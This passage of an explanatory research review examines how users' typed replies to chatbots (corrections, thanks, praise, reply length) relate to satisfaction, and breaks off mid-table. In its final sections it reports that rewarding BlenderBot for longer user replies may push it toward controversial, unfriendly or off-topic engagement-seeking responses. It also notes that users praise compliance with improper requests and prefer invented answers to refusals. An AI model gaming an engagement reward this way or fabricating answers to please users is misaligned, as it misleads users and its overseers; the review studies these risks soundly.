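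Corrections typed to an assistant may differ from spoken ones more in when they come than in how they are worded. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of people developing software with AI, points out that generative systems return much larger pieces of work than older conversational agents did, and that people find this work harder to inspect. The caller who wanted Reuver knew at once that Winsum was wrong, but a programmer who receives 300 lines of code may reply "great, now add a login page" and find the fault three turns later. The correction is still good evidence that something went wrong, but a developer who attributed it to the assistant turn just before it would blame the wrong turn.

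### Politeness without anyone to offend

If hedges and accounts protect the other person's feelings, users should drop them with a machine and keep the substance. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found this pattern in customer service. They had a language model score customers' messages to human agents and to chatbots from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, but informativeness, clarity and strength of emotion didn't differ significantly. But the customers were explaining what they needed, not correcting a mistake, so the result supports the prediction only by analogy.

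Zhang and Yu also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter, although none of their six scores measured length. An example they made for training shows that style alone can change a message's length. A customer asks for flights and hotels in Paris in 21 words. Their blunt version of much the same request, "paris next month. flights hotels?", has 5 words, and their formal version has 28.

Zhang and Yu summarize an earlier study with more direct evidence about length. In chat services where software and human agents worked together, users who knew that a person was involved wrote more words per message, mainly because they cared what impression they made.

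If a user declined an assistant's offer as Ann declined Bella's, but without the tact, the reply would be six words long instead of 30. The 24-word correction of the wedding toast would be hardly any shorter without tact.

Less politeness could even make length a better sign of trouble in some exchanges. The Dutch callers' thanks brought their untroubled replies closer in length to their corrections, so the difference should be larger if users of an assistant don't say thank you.

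Users' politeness also changes during a conversation. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,684 participants. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) reports that politeness in this experiment declined faster when people dealt with an AI than with another person, and that a human-like avatar slowed the decline. A user's tenth reply may therefore be shorter than the first even if the assistant's answers are just as good.

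*No Universal Courtesy* also describes an experiment in which 25 people used ChatGPT by voice and by text. They used more polite expressions when they spoke. Because the partner was the same in both conditions, the medium itself seems to affect politeness, though the sample is small. The result suggests that calls to a timetable computer may overstate how polite people are when they type.

In current use there may be little politeness left to lose. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an automated system to label the user's tone in almost 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from April and May 2026:

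| Tone toward the assistant | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Blunt | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite | 5.6% |
| Rude | 0.9% |
| Deferential | 0.4% |

Rudeness was so rare that bluntness can't usually mean anger, and a developer who treated a missing "please" as a sign of annoyance would raise many false alarms. The exact shares may be inaccurate, because the researchers had checked each set of labels against only ten conversations from another collection, revising their instructions until the system matched all ten. A system tuned this way may do worse on other conversations.

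Users still sometimes soften what they type to an assistant. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, counted hedges, apologies, thanks and indirect requests in 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT. Users' rate was slightly higher than ChatGPT's, by about four per thousand words. This comparison doesn't measure how much more the same users would soften a message to a person.

Individual users also differ widely. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) sorts the users in 30 conversations about cooking into types that range from "Hyperpolite" to "Hyperefficient". One user might write only "no, without onions", while another makes the same correction in a paragraph with two apologies. Developers who test their measures on simulated users would miss this variation. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), language models playing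 the user were polite in 99.84% of cases, while the tone of real users varied.

### Who does the clarifying

Shaikh and colleagues studied grounding, the work people do to make sure they understand each other. Their coding scheme has three groups of actions. Some advance the conversation, such as acknowledging an answer or following it up. Some are attempts to settle an uncertainty, such as asking what the other party meant. The rest address a failure by correcting it, rewording the request or starting again.

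They applied the scheme to two collections of typed conversations with AI models (WildChat and logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat) and to MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant for another. A language model did most of the labelling. It scored 0.74 for spotting repairs in a set of hand-labelled messages, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Corrections and reworded requests made up about 23% of users' turns with the AI models and 7% with the person playing the assistant. Users asked the models for clarification in 6% of their turns, while the models asked in 2% of theirs. When a person played the assistant, users asked in 3% of their turns and the assistant in 2%. The conversations covered different tasks, so the partner can't explain the whole difference. But people still repair misunderstandings when typing to a machine, and they seem to have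 more of them to repair.

The models rarely followed up, either. Users followed up 15.6 times as often as the models, but only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants. Instead, 45% of the models' turns gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. In the Dutch calls, by contrast, nearly every system turn was a question, and the type of question largely determined the length of the reply. A user who has received a long answer and no question is much freer to choose how much to write. The models in the chat logs are now old, though, and newer assistants may ask more questions.

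Trouble clustered in typed messages, as it does in speech. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message addressed a failure rose from 12% to 30% when their previous message had also done so.

The assistant also isn't always at fault. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the user's request alone, whether the next message would address a failure. Shown two requests, only one of which led to such a message, the model identified the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some requests, such as "I need to remove a heart", would probably lead to trouble whatever the assistant wrote. In the newer Claude conversations, Shao and colleagues attributed 19% of the friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, to the user alone, and another 42% to a vague request that the model then misread. A correction is therefore evidence that the answer missed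 what the user wanted, but weaker evidence that a better assistant would have got it right.

People may also repair differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a study in which participants conversed with a software agent through text or through a person who spoke its words. Only some knew that the words came from software, and what participants believed affected how they repaired problems. Rates of repair between friends are therefore a poor guide to rates with an assistant, even if the forms of repair are the same.

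### Which spoken cues to carry over

Corrections are the safest cue to apply to typed messages, because users need them to get what they want, whatever they think of the assistant. In the Claude conversations that contained friction, users corrected the problem directly in 49.7% and reworded their request in 22.3%. "No" also carries over, but typed messages lack the intonation that helped Dutch listeners tell a "no" that signals a problem from a polite refusal, so a program has to check what the "no" responds to.

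Repetition survives as well, and a program can detect it without relying on length. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for it in more than 84,000 conversations about money and health. They removed common words from each message and compared it with the user's earlier ones, taking the highest of three scores:

similarity = the largest of

- the match between the two strings of characters
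- shared words ÷ all distinct words in the two messages
- 0.85 × shared words ÷ distinct words in the shorter message

They counted a message as a repetition if it scored at least 0.72. Suppose a user's first request is reduced to five words: "funny", "toast", "sister", "wedding" and "canoe". A later message reduced to "toast" and "wedding" shares both of its words with the first, so the third score is 0.85 × 2/2 = 0.85. A message that repeats all five words and adds four new ones also gets 0.85 × 5/5 = 0.85. Both count as repetitions, though one is less than half as long as the original and the other is nearly twice as long. This is useful because, as the American train callers showed, people often leave words out when they repeat a request.

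The rule can still mistake satisfaction for trouble, because a user who loved the toast and asks for another funny one for the same wedding will repeat most of the first request. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained a program to find users who say outright that an answer confused them, as in "I don't get your answer".

Hedges and accounts are weaker cues than they are in speech. Their absence is almost no evidence when most users are blunt. They may be informative when a user is normally curt, but a hyperpolite user may start every message with "sorry, could you possibly". Delay is weaker still, since the log doesn't show whether the user was reluctant or just reading, typing or away.

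Reply length keeps part of its meaning in typed messages. A typed correction should usually be longer than a typed "thanks", for the same reason that the Dutch callers needed more words to correct a station than to confirm it. The spoken evidence doesn't show how a correction should compare in length with a satisfied user's next request, and the size of the effect can't carry over from calls in which nine words counted as long. Users can also now supply information without writing it. Shao and colleagues report that Claude's users dealt with friction by, among other things, pasting in text or code that the assistant couldn't reach, or uploading a screenshot instead. A user who uploads a picture of an error log with no message has made the same repair as one who pastes in the text, but with a reply length of zero.

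## What replies in chatbot logs reveal about dissatisfaction

A log records what users typed, but not what they thought of the answer. To test whether a correction, a thank-you or a long reply tracks dissatisfaction, researchers need a separate measure of the user's opinion. Some have asked the users, and others have asked outside raters to judge the answers. Others have inferred the opinion from the reply itself, as the ChatGPT usage study did when it sorted exchanges by the user's follow-up message. This last method can show what people write, but not how often their replies are misleading about their opinions.

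### What users did after an answer they disliked

In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 107 people to review their last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations. Participants marked answers they had disliked, rated how dissatisfied they were, and pointed to any later message in which they had tried to fix the problem. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 377 disliked GPT-3.5 answers, reported by 94 people.

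| What the user did | Share of recorded reactions | What this includes |
|---|---|---|
| Spelled out the request | 38.4% | Adding detail, background or a condition such as "make it shorter" |
| Nothing to fix the problem | 34.4% | Letting it go or ending the conversation |
| Pointed out or corrected an error | 15.3% | Saying the answer was wrong, supplying the right one, or asking "Are you sure?" |
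| Reused the request | 9.4% | Sending it again, putting it in capitals, or typing only "more" |
| Changed the task | 2.5% | Splitting it into smaller tasks or asking for something else |

The most common reaction was to give ChatGPT more information, which fits the idea that trouble makes replies longer. But some of these messages were very short, and the researchers didn't report word counts. Users did nothing to fix the problem about a third of the time, or 47% when the researchers gave each participant equal weight.

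Users told ChatGPT that something was wrong or questioned its answer in only about one reaction in seven. A program that looked only for explicit complaints would miss most of the dissatisfaction.

Participants' reactions also depended on the type of fault. They most often complained that ChatGPT had misunderstood what they wanted, but they rated inaccurate answers as the most dissatisfying. They tended to respond to inaccurate answers by pointing out the error. When ChatGPT refused to answer or its reasoning was unclear, they often gave up. One user who quit was "not looking forward to explaining myself any further than my original prompt".

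Users who knew more about language models pointed out or corrected errors in 18.7% of their reactions, compared with 6.1% for those who knew less, although the two groups didn't differ significantly in how dissatisfied they were. A developer who counted corrections to measure dissatisfaction would therefore overrepresent the more knowledgeable users.

These figures don't give likelihood ratios, because participants didn't record what they did after answers they liked. People also add detail after a good answer. For example, someone who loves a wedding toast the assistant wrote may reply with three sentences about the speech they need next.

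### How well a program can guess

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used the English conversations from this collection to test whether a program could recognize dissatisfaction in the user's next message. The 107 conversations they used contained 824 user messages, and 147 of these (17.8%) came right after an answer the user had marked as dissatisfying. The researchers had excluded another 50 conversations that ended at a disliked answer because there was no reply to study.

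They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. The program scores each reply for signs of dissatisfaction, and the researchers rank the replies from highest score to lowest. Each time they reach a dissatisfied reply, they can work out the precision so far, meaning the share of replies down to that point that were dissatisfied. The area is roughly the average of those precisions:

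area ≈ sum of the precisions at each dissatisfied reply ÷ number of dissatisfied replies

Suppose there are ten replies, and the two dissatisfied ones rank first and fifth. Precision at those ranks is 1/1 and 2/5, so the area is about (1 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.7. A perfect ranking would score 1. A random ranking of a large set would score close to the overall share of dissatisfied replies, which is 17.8% in this test.

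The table gives results for three of the programs. BERT-small is a small language model that the researchers trained on part of the data. GPT-5.1, now an older OpenAI model, received written instructions but no examples. The anomaly detector looked for messages unusual compared with the rest.

| What the program saw | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answer | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
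| The user's reply | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| The answer and the reply | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous message and the reply | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

BERT-small did best on the reply alone, but 33.1% is far from reliable. If a developer flagged replies at that precision, two out of three flags would be false alarms. The corresponding likelihood ratio is:

(33.1 ÷ 66.9) ÷ (17.8 ÷ 82.2) ≈ 2.3

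The same calculation gives about 1.6 for GPT-5.1. These ratios reflect everything the programs could detect in the wording of a reply, not just its length.

BERT-small did almost as well with only the assistant's answer as with the user's reply. The gap of about one point is smaller than the variation between the five random splits of the data, so there is little evidence that the reply was more useful for this model. GPT-5.1 did significantly better with the reply than with the answer, but it did worse when given both, perhaps because it misclassified changes of subject as annoyance. In one exchange, the assistant explained how to write a search function and the user responded with a single line of code. The model classified the reply as dissatisfied, although the user hadn't marked the answer as dissatisfying.

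The labels limit how well any program could score. Kim, Lee and colleagues asked participants to find answers they disliked and paid extra for additional ones, but they didn't have to judge every answer. Some of the 677 replies in the other group may follow answers that users disliked but didn't mark. The trained program's score could also be too high, because messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data.

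The anomaly detector improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it could compare the reply with the same user's previous message. This gives some support to judging users against their own habits, although the detector compared meaning and style as well as length. The improvement didn't clearly carry over to Polish, Spanish or Japanese, where the researchers had far less data. The Spanish set had only six dissatisfied replies.

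### Two lengths that are easy to misread

Saito and colleagues report average lengths of 10.4 and 27.6 words for two groups of dissatisfied replies. The shorter group contains 30 replies that the detector rated as more unusual when given the user's previous message. The longer group contains 24 that it ranked as highly unusual with or without that context.

The difference makes sense because a short message is often hard to interpret without context. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches, disliked the answer, and replied "SHORTER". On its own, that word could be a complaint or just the next instruction. A longer reply has more room to explain what was wrong.

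So dissatisfied replies can be very short, but the two averages don't show whether they are usually shorter or longer than satisfied ones. The averages also don't describe dissatisfied replies in general, because the researchers chose both groups based on their detector scores.

Even the full wording of a reply can be ambiguous. A user who had asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick got them, disliked the answer, and wrote "5 more". A user who was enjoying the list could have typed the same thing. In the Japanese data, one user told ChatGPT "no" and explained that they meant a show currently on television, but hadn't marked the answer as dissatisfying. The user may not have minded much that the answer missed the point.

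### Complaints are common and praise is rare

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in what users wrote, without asking them what they thought. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. After excluding offensive and non-English ones, they had 223, and 77 of these contained 101 pieces of feedback:

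| Type of feedback | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer left out | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Says the answer is wrong and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The researchers then used a language model to extract feedback from the whole collection and found about 15 times as many negative cases as positive ones. They point out that users have more practical reason to correct a model than to thank it, because a correction can get them a better answer. The absence of thanks is therefore very weak evidence of dissatisfaction.

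The totals depend on what counts as negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, although they also see it as a sign that the answer was on the right track. Liu and colleagues use the same categories and give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of a reply from a user who wasn't fully satisfied, though that user may have been quite happy with the plot. Using these broad categories, Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages in a random sample of WildChat conversations.

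Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. The model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 134 passages in the hand-labeled conversations, of which 58 were correct, so its precision was 43%. Its recall was 58%. Some of the errors were debatable. When an assistant offered to explain how it worked, the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model classified this as a request for missing information, while the human reader considered it a new question.

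Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with examples and tested it on conversations in which they had labeled every user message after the first. The prompt's precision was 61% and its recall was 36%. By their labels, about 67% of the messages contained feedback, so flagging every message would have given higher precision.

Praise depends on the task as well as the answer. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored 0.55 for creativity, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen requests. Users also tend to praise compliance with improper requests. A developer who rewarded praise might therefore partly be rewarding creative tasks and such compliance.

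### Does a complaint identify a bad answer?

If the answers users complain about are the ones a model most needs to improve, training on better versions of them should help more than training on better versions of random answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers from the logs, giving it either the original request alone or the request along with the first answer and the user's complaint. They also tried a simpler method, training the models toward praised answers and away from criticized ones.

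They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and harder ones from WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat, and higher is better.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Toward praised answers, away from criticized ones | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
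| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Criticized answers, rewritten from the request alone | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Criticized answers, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Rewriting answers using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but much lower scores on the hard ones than the other two kinds of rewriting. Choosing criticized answers instead of random ones helped only Vicuna, and only on the short questions. On the hard questions, it made no significant difference for Vicuna and lowered Mistral's scores. With LMSYS data, using the complaint again lowered scores on the hard questions, and it improved scores on the short ones only for Vicuna.

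Most of the improvement over the untrained models seems to have come from copying a stronger model, not from knowing which answers users had criticized. In an earlier study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on answers that had drawn praise, and a human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The originals had no training as chat assistants, so we also can't tell from those comparisons how much the praise itself contributed.

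Liu and colleagues suggest that the hard questions state more clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely. A separate comparison fits this explanation. In it, the researchers used an answer-scoring program to compare rewrites made with and without the complaint. The program scored the version that used the complaint higher 19% of the time when given only the original LMSYS request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint.

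One likely reason is that complaints often contain new requests. A user who writes "It should be short, with no jokes" may never have asked for that in the first message. The reply is good evidence of what they want now, but weaker evidence that the first answer was a poor response to the original request.

### When other people judge the answer

Outside raters can judge an answer's quality without relying on what the user wrote next. In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied 2,061 exchanges from Naver Cue:, a Korean conversational search engine. Trained evaluators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and a program sorted the users' next messages by type with 73% accuracy.

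Users were more likely to clarify what they wanted, rule something out or replace one condition with another after answers that the evaluators rated less satisfactory. For example, someone looking for a housewarming gift might write "not candles" or "for a couple with a baby, then". These signs of trouble can appear in replies of only a few words. The researchers had removed exchanges in which the search engine failed completely, so the results mostly compare good answers with mediocre ones.

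An evaluator's opinion may differ from the user's, however. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, collected ratings from 90 people on 6,474 answers in Chinese conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills. They then had a language model predict the ratings from the request and the answer. Without information about the user, its predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21, depending on the instructions. Adding a summary of how that user had rated earlier answers raised the correlation to 0.36. People apparently have different standards, so any general judge of answers is a poor substitute for asking the users themselves.

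User satisfaction isn't the same as accuracy. Participants in the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, though they liked genuine answers best. An assistant that declines a question it can't answer may therefore get more dissatisfied replies than one that invents an answer.

Other researchers have considered both the user's reply and the quality of the answer. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model scored satisfaction in programming conversations and human reviewers checked the scores. The reviewers treated errors reported in the next message as dissatisfaction and thanks as satisfaction, and they agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. This shows that people and a model can judge satisfaction similarly, but nobody asked the programmers whether those judgements were right.

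Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, instead started from conversations already labeled as satisfying or not. Their method, SPUR, has a language model turn these examples into a list of signs and then use the list to score new conversations. They found it more accurate than methods that convert the text into numbers without explaining what they detect. But SPUR sorts users only into satisfied and dissatisfied. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) had to add a neutral category to test it, which may be where a user who pastes in the next line of code belongs.

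*WildFeedback* (2024) lists sharing more personal details or opinions as one sign of a satisfied user, which supports reading long replies as satisfaction. The list is a guide for raters and doesn't show how often satisfied users do this.

### The comparison still missing

No published study appears to report the length of replies from satisfied and dissatisfied users of a language model. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied the number of turns rather than the length of replies. Paranjape and colleagues compared the length of users' turns with their ratings, but for a spoken chatbot that predates current assistants.

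*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, gives eight examples of frustration, which range from 2 words ("ur wrong") to 19 and average 10. Its six examples of thanks range from 2 to 7 words and average 4. This is only rough evidence, because the researchers chose the examples as illustrations and satisfied users rarely say thank you. Most of their replies are probably new requests, which can be any length. Students who expressed frustration were also less likely to continue, so the most annoyed users may soon disappear from the log.

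Researchers could make the comparison with existing data. Saito and colleagues used 147 dissatisfied English replies and 677 others. If 30% of the dissatisfied replies and 15% of the others were long, the likelihood ratio would be 2. The difference would be almost four times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance, but this calculation treats the replies as independent and some came from the same person. The Chinese conversations would be a better test because users rated the answers they liked as well as those they didn't.

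Until someone does this, the evidence for most features will remain incomplete. Many of the figures below show only how often users do something after a bad answer, or how common that behavior is among all feedback.

| Feature | What it is evidence of | Best figure available | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The answer missed what the user wanted | 15.3% of reactions to disliked answers pointed out, corrected or questioned an error, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues | It may contain a new wish, and knowledgeable users make more corrections |
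| Rephrased request | The user is trying again for a usable answer | 37 of the 101 pieces of feedback found by Don-Yehiya and colleagues | The first request may have been unclear |
| Repeated constraint | The answer ignored an instruction | None for constraints alone; 9.4% of reactions to disliked answers reused the request or a shortcut such as "more" | A pleased user who wants another version may repeat the same conditions |
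| "No" | The user rejects something | None for language models; in the Dutch train calls, 57% of errors after explicit questions drew a "no" | It may answer the assistant's question or decline an offer |
| Thanks | The user got what they needed, or is finishing | 9 of 101 pieces of feedback, counted together with praise | Most satisfied users don't say it, and some haven't noticed an error |
| Topic change | The user is finished, or has given up | 2.5% of reactions to disliked answers changed the task | Users also move on after good answers |
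| Praise | The user is pleased | About one positive case for every 15 negative ones, counted together with thanks | It is more common after creative requests, and some users praise harmful answers |
| Profanity | The user may be annoyed | None for profanity itself; 0.9% of recent Claude conversations had a rude tone | It is probably rare, and the user may be swearing at something else |
| Length | How much the user had to say | No comparison of satisfied and dissatisfied users; two groups of dissatisfied replies averaged 10.4 and 27.6 words | A complaint can be one word, and a happy user's next request can be long |

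## What happens when a model is rewarded for longer replies

Comparing satisfied and dissatisfied users would show what long replies mean in today's logs, but rewarding a chatbot for getting long replies could change that. A chatbot can get a long reply by delighting a user, but also by asking a question, misunderstanding a request or starting an argument.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of reward on BlenderBot, a chatbot for casual conversation. They warn in the abstract that optimizing for conversation length can make a chatbot more controversial or unfriendly. Their figures for reply length support that warning only weakly. The same figures suggest that the chatbot would ask more questions.

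### Choosing the best of 20 responses

The researchers had 3.1 million BlenderBot messages and as many from users, all from August 2022 to January 2023. They labeled each BlenderBot message as good or bad based only on what the user did next. Under one rule, a message was good if the user replied at all. Two others required a reply of at least 5 words and at least 20 words, respectively. Three more required at least 5 words and a suitable tone, which another program judged. The researchers called these signals coarse and noted that a long reply could be a tirade.

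They then trained a classifier for each rule to estimate how likely a BlenderBot message was to count as good, given the conversation so far. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad messages, the 20-word classifier was right 76% of the time, the any-reply classifier 68% and the 5-word classifier 62%. The researchers also tried to predict how many words the user would write in the rest of the conversation, but dropped that signal because accuracy stayed below 60%.

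Finally, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate responses to the same message, and the researchers kept the one that the classifier scored highest. They didn't retrain BlenderBot. As a control, they also kept the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, a method that uses no information about users' reactions.

Crowdworkers compared each chosen response with BlenderBot's ordinary one and picked the more sensible, engaging and friendly response. Five people judged each pair. GPT-3.5 separately labeled the behavior shown in each response. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the chosen response won minus the percentage it lost.

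| What the researchers selected for | Lead with judges | Seeks information | Off-topic | Insincere | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 11.5% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Highest probability | +3.0 | 43.0% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 16.0% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 or more words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
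| Reply of 5 or more words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 or more words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 or more words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 12.0% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The 20-word signal did best with the judges. Its responses won 43% of comparisons, lost 31% and tied the rest. This somewhat supports the view that long replies show satisfaction, since selecting for them produced responses that people preferred. The chosen responses were only about two words longer than BlenderBot's usual 20, so their length probably doesn't explain much of the lead.

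The lead may be somewhat exaggerated, though. The researchers collected a second 100 judgments only for signals that had done well in the first 100, which favors signals with a lucky start. A simple two-sided test on the wins and losses gives a p-value of about 0.05, so a lead this large would appear about one time in 20 if the two kinds of response were equally good. In a direct comparison with the most probable responses, the lead shrank to 7.5 points.

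Pang and colleagues also never put the new versions online, so they couldn't measure whether real users wrote more. The 20-word classifier's average score rose from 0.33 for ordinary responses to 0.71 for the chosen ones. But they chose those responses for their high scores, so some of the increase will reflect the classifier's mistakes.

### How much of the difference could be chance

The behavior figures each come from 200 responses, so 17.0% and 24.5% mean 34 and 49 controversial responses. The researchers reported significance tests for the judges' preferences but not for these behaviors. A rough test divides the difference between two shares by the amount of random variation we would expect:

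z = (b − a) ÷ √(2m(1 − m) ÷ n)

Here *a* and *b* are the two shares, *m* is their average and *n* is 200. For controversial responses under the any-reply reward, *z* is 0.075 ÷ 0.0406, or about 1.85, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The same calculation gives the other values below.

| Behavior | Compared | Shares | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Ordinary and any reply | 17.0% and 24.5% | 0.06 |
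| Controversial | Ordinary and 20 words | 17.0% and 17.0% | 1 |
| Controversial | 5 words and 5 joyful words | 19.0% and 8.5% | 0.002 |
| Unfriendly | Ordinary and 20 words (or any reply) | 9.0% and 12.5% | 0.26 |
| Seeks information | Ordinary and 20 words | 32.5% and 46.0% | 0.006 |
| Seeks information | Ordinary and 5 words | 32.5% and 56.0% | Below 0.001 |
| Seeks information | Highest probability and 20 words | 43.0% and 46.0% | 0.55 |
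| Seeks information | Highest probability and 5 words | 43.0% and 56.0% | 0.009 |

These tests treat the two sets of responses as unrelated, but both sets answered the same conversations. A paired test, which uses only the conversations where just one of the two responses was controversial, would be better. If a heated topic tends to make both responses controversial, the paired test could give a lower p-value. For the any-reply reward, the p-value would fall below 0.05 if at least 13 of the 34 conversations with a controversial ordinary response also had a controversial new one. We would expect about eight by chance, so 13 or more is quite possible.

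The increase in unfriendliness would be less likely to reach statistical significance in a paired test. Its p-value would fall below 0.05 only if at least 16 of the 18 conversations with an unfriendly ordinary response also had an unfriendly new one. But the sample is too small to rule out a real effect. The unpaired test would have needed about 1,200 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9.0% to 12.5%.

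Some differences in the table of behaviors could also be due to chance. The paper compares seven selection methods with ordinary BlenderBot on six measures, including one for questions that are also off-topic. Of these 42 comparisons, we would expect about two to have p-values below 0.05 even if none of the methods changed anything. GPT-3.5's labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time, but even a few wrong labels matter when the differences are three or four points.

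This changes how we should read the paper's warning, because the clearest sign of more controversy comes from rewarding any reply, regardless of length. Rewarding replies of 20 words left controversy unchanged, and its apparent effect on unfriendliness could easily be due to chance. The paper gives stronger evidence that adding joy to a length requirement reduces controversy than that length alone increases it.

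There is another reason to doubt that the 20-word classifier favored controversy. If each of the 20 candidates had an independent 17% chance of being controversial, 98% of the sets would contain at least one controversial response, and a classifier that strongly favored such responses could have picked one almost every time. The real figure is lower because candidates written for the same conversation tend to be similar, but controversy could still have increased substantially.

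### Questions as a way to get longer replies

The length rewards most changed how often the chatbot sought information, either by asking a question or by saying something like "tell me about the dune". The rate rose from 32.5% to 46% with the 20-word reward and to 56% with the 5-word reward. Asking the user something is usually enough to get five words in reply.

But the control weakens this result for the 20-word reward. Choosing the most probable response, with no reward for length, raised the share to 43%, only three percentage points from the share with the 20-word reward. The control is imperfect because stock questions such as "What about you?" may be especially probable. Still, only the 5-word reward clearly led to more questions than choosing by probability did.

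The chatbot's off-topic requests for information also rose, from 3.0% of responses to 8.0% under the 5-word reward (unpaired p ≈ 0.03). Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may be asking slightly irrelevant questions to keep the user engaged.

In the Stanford experiment, however, people speaking to a chatbot gave longer replies to statements than to questions. Both results can be true, because a question may get a short answer from someone who otherwise wouldn't have replied. That would help a chatbot more under a 5-word threshold than under a 20-word one, which fits the difference between 56% and 46%.

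Reddit data show a similar connection between questions and replies. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared comments by their number of direct replies, the length of the discussion below them, and their net upvotes (upvotes minus downvotes). The two reply measures correlated with each other at 0.86 but with net upvotes at only 0.35 and 0.33. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a comment may upvote it without replying.

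Words such as "why", "how" and "anyone" were more common in comments that drew replies, while "awesome", "thanks" and "lol" were more common in those that didn't. The researchers trained models to predict each kind of feedback and gave them several possible responses to the statement "I love NLP!" (NLP is the study of language by computer). "Can you tell me how it works?" scored highest for starting a long discussion, at 0.70, while a link to a free textbook scored 0.41. The textbook link scored highest for upvotes, at 0.61, while the question scored 0.35. A reward for replies would favor the question, even though readers were more likely to upvote the link.

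This doesn't prove that upvotes are a better measure of quality. When people chose between pairs of machine-written responses, their preferences correlated at 0.470 with a model based on upvotes and at 0.467 and 0.465 with the two based on replies. These differences are much smaller than the margins of error. All three models also included a score for how human a response seemed, which probably explains much of their similarity. Gao and colleagues also measured the number of replies rather than their length.

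A question can be the best reply. An assistant writing a wedding toast, for example, should probably ask who will be listening. But once it has the answer, a reward based on the length of the user's reply gives it no credit for writing the toast unless the toast leads the user to write more.

### Would the reward favor confusing answers?

Pang and colleagues didn't measure whether responses confused people. The closest measure they had was the share of responses that were off-topic, which rose from 11.5% to 15.0% under the 20-word reward. That difference could easily be due to chance.

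The Dutch train calls allow a rough calculation. Suppose a developer had rewarded the timetable systems with one point for every word in the caller's next reply. The averages from Krahmer and colleagues would then rank the systems' questions as follows:

| Rank | System's question | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
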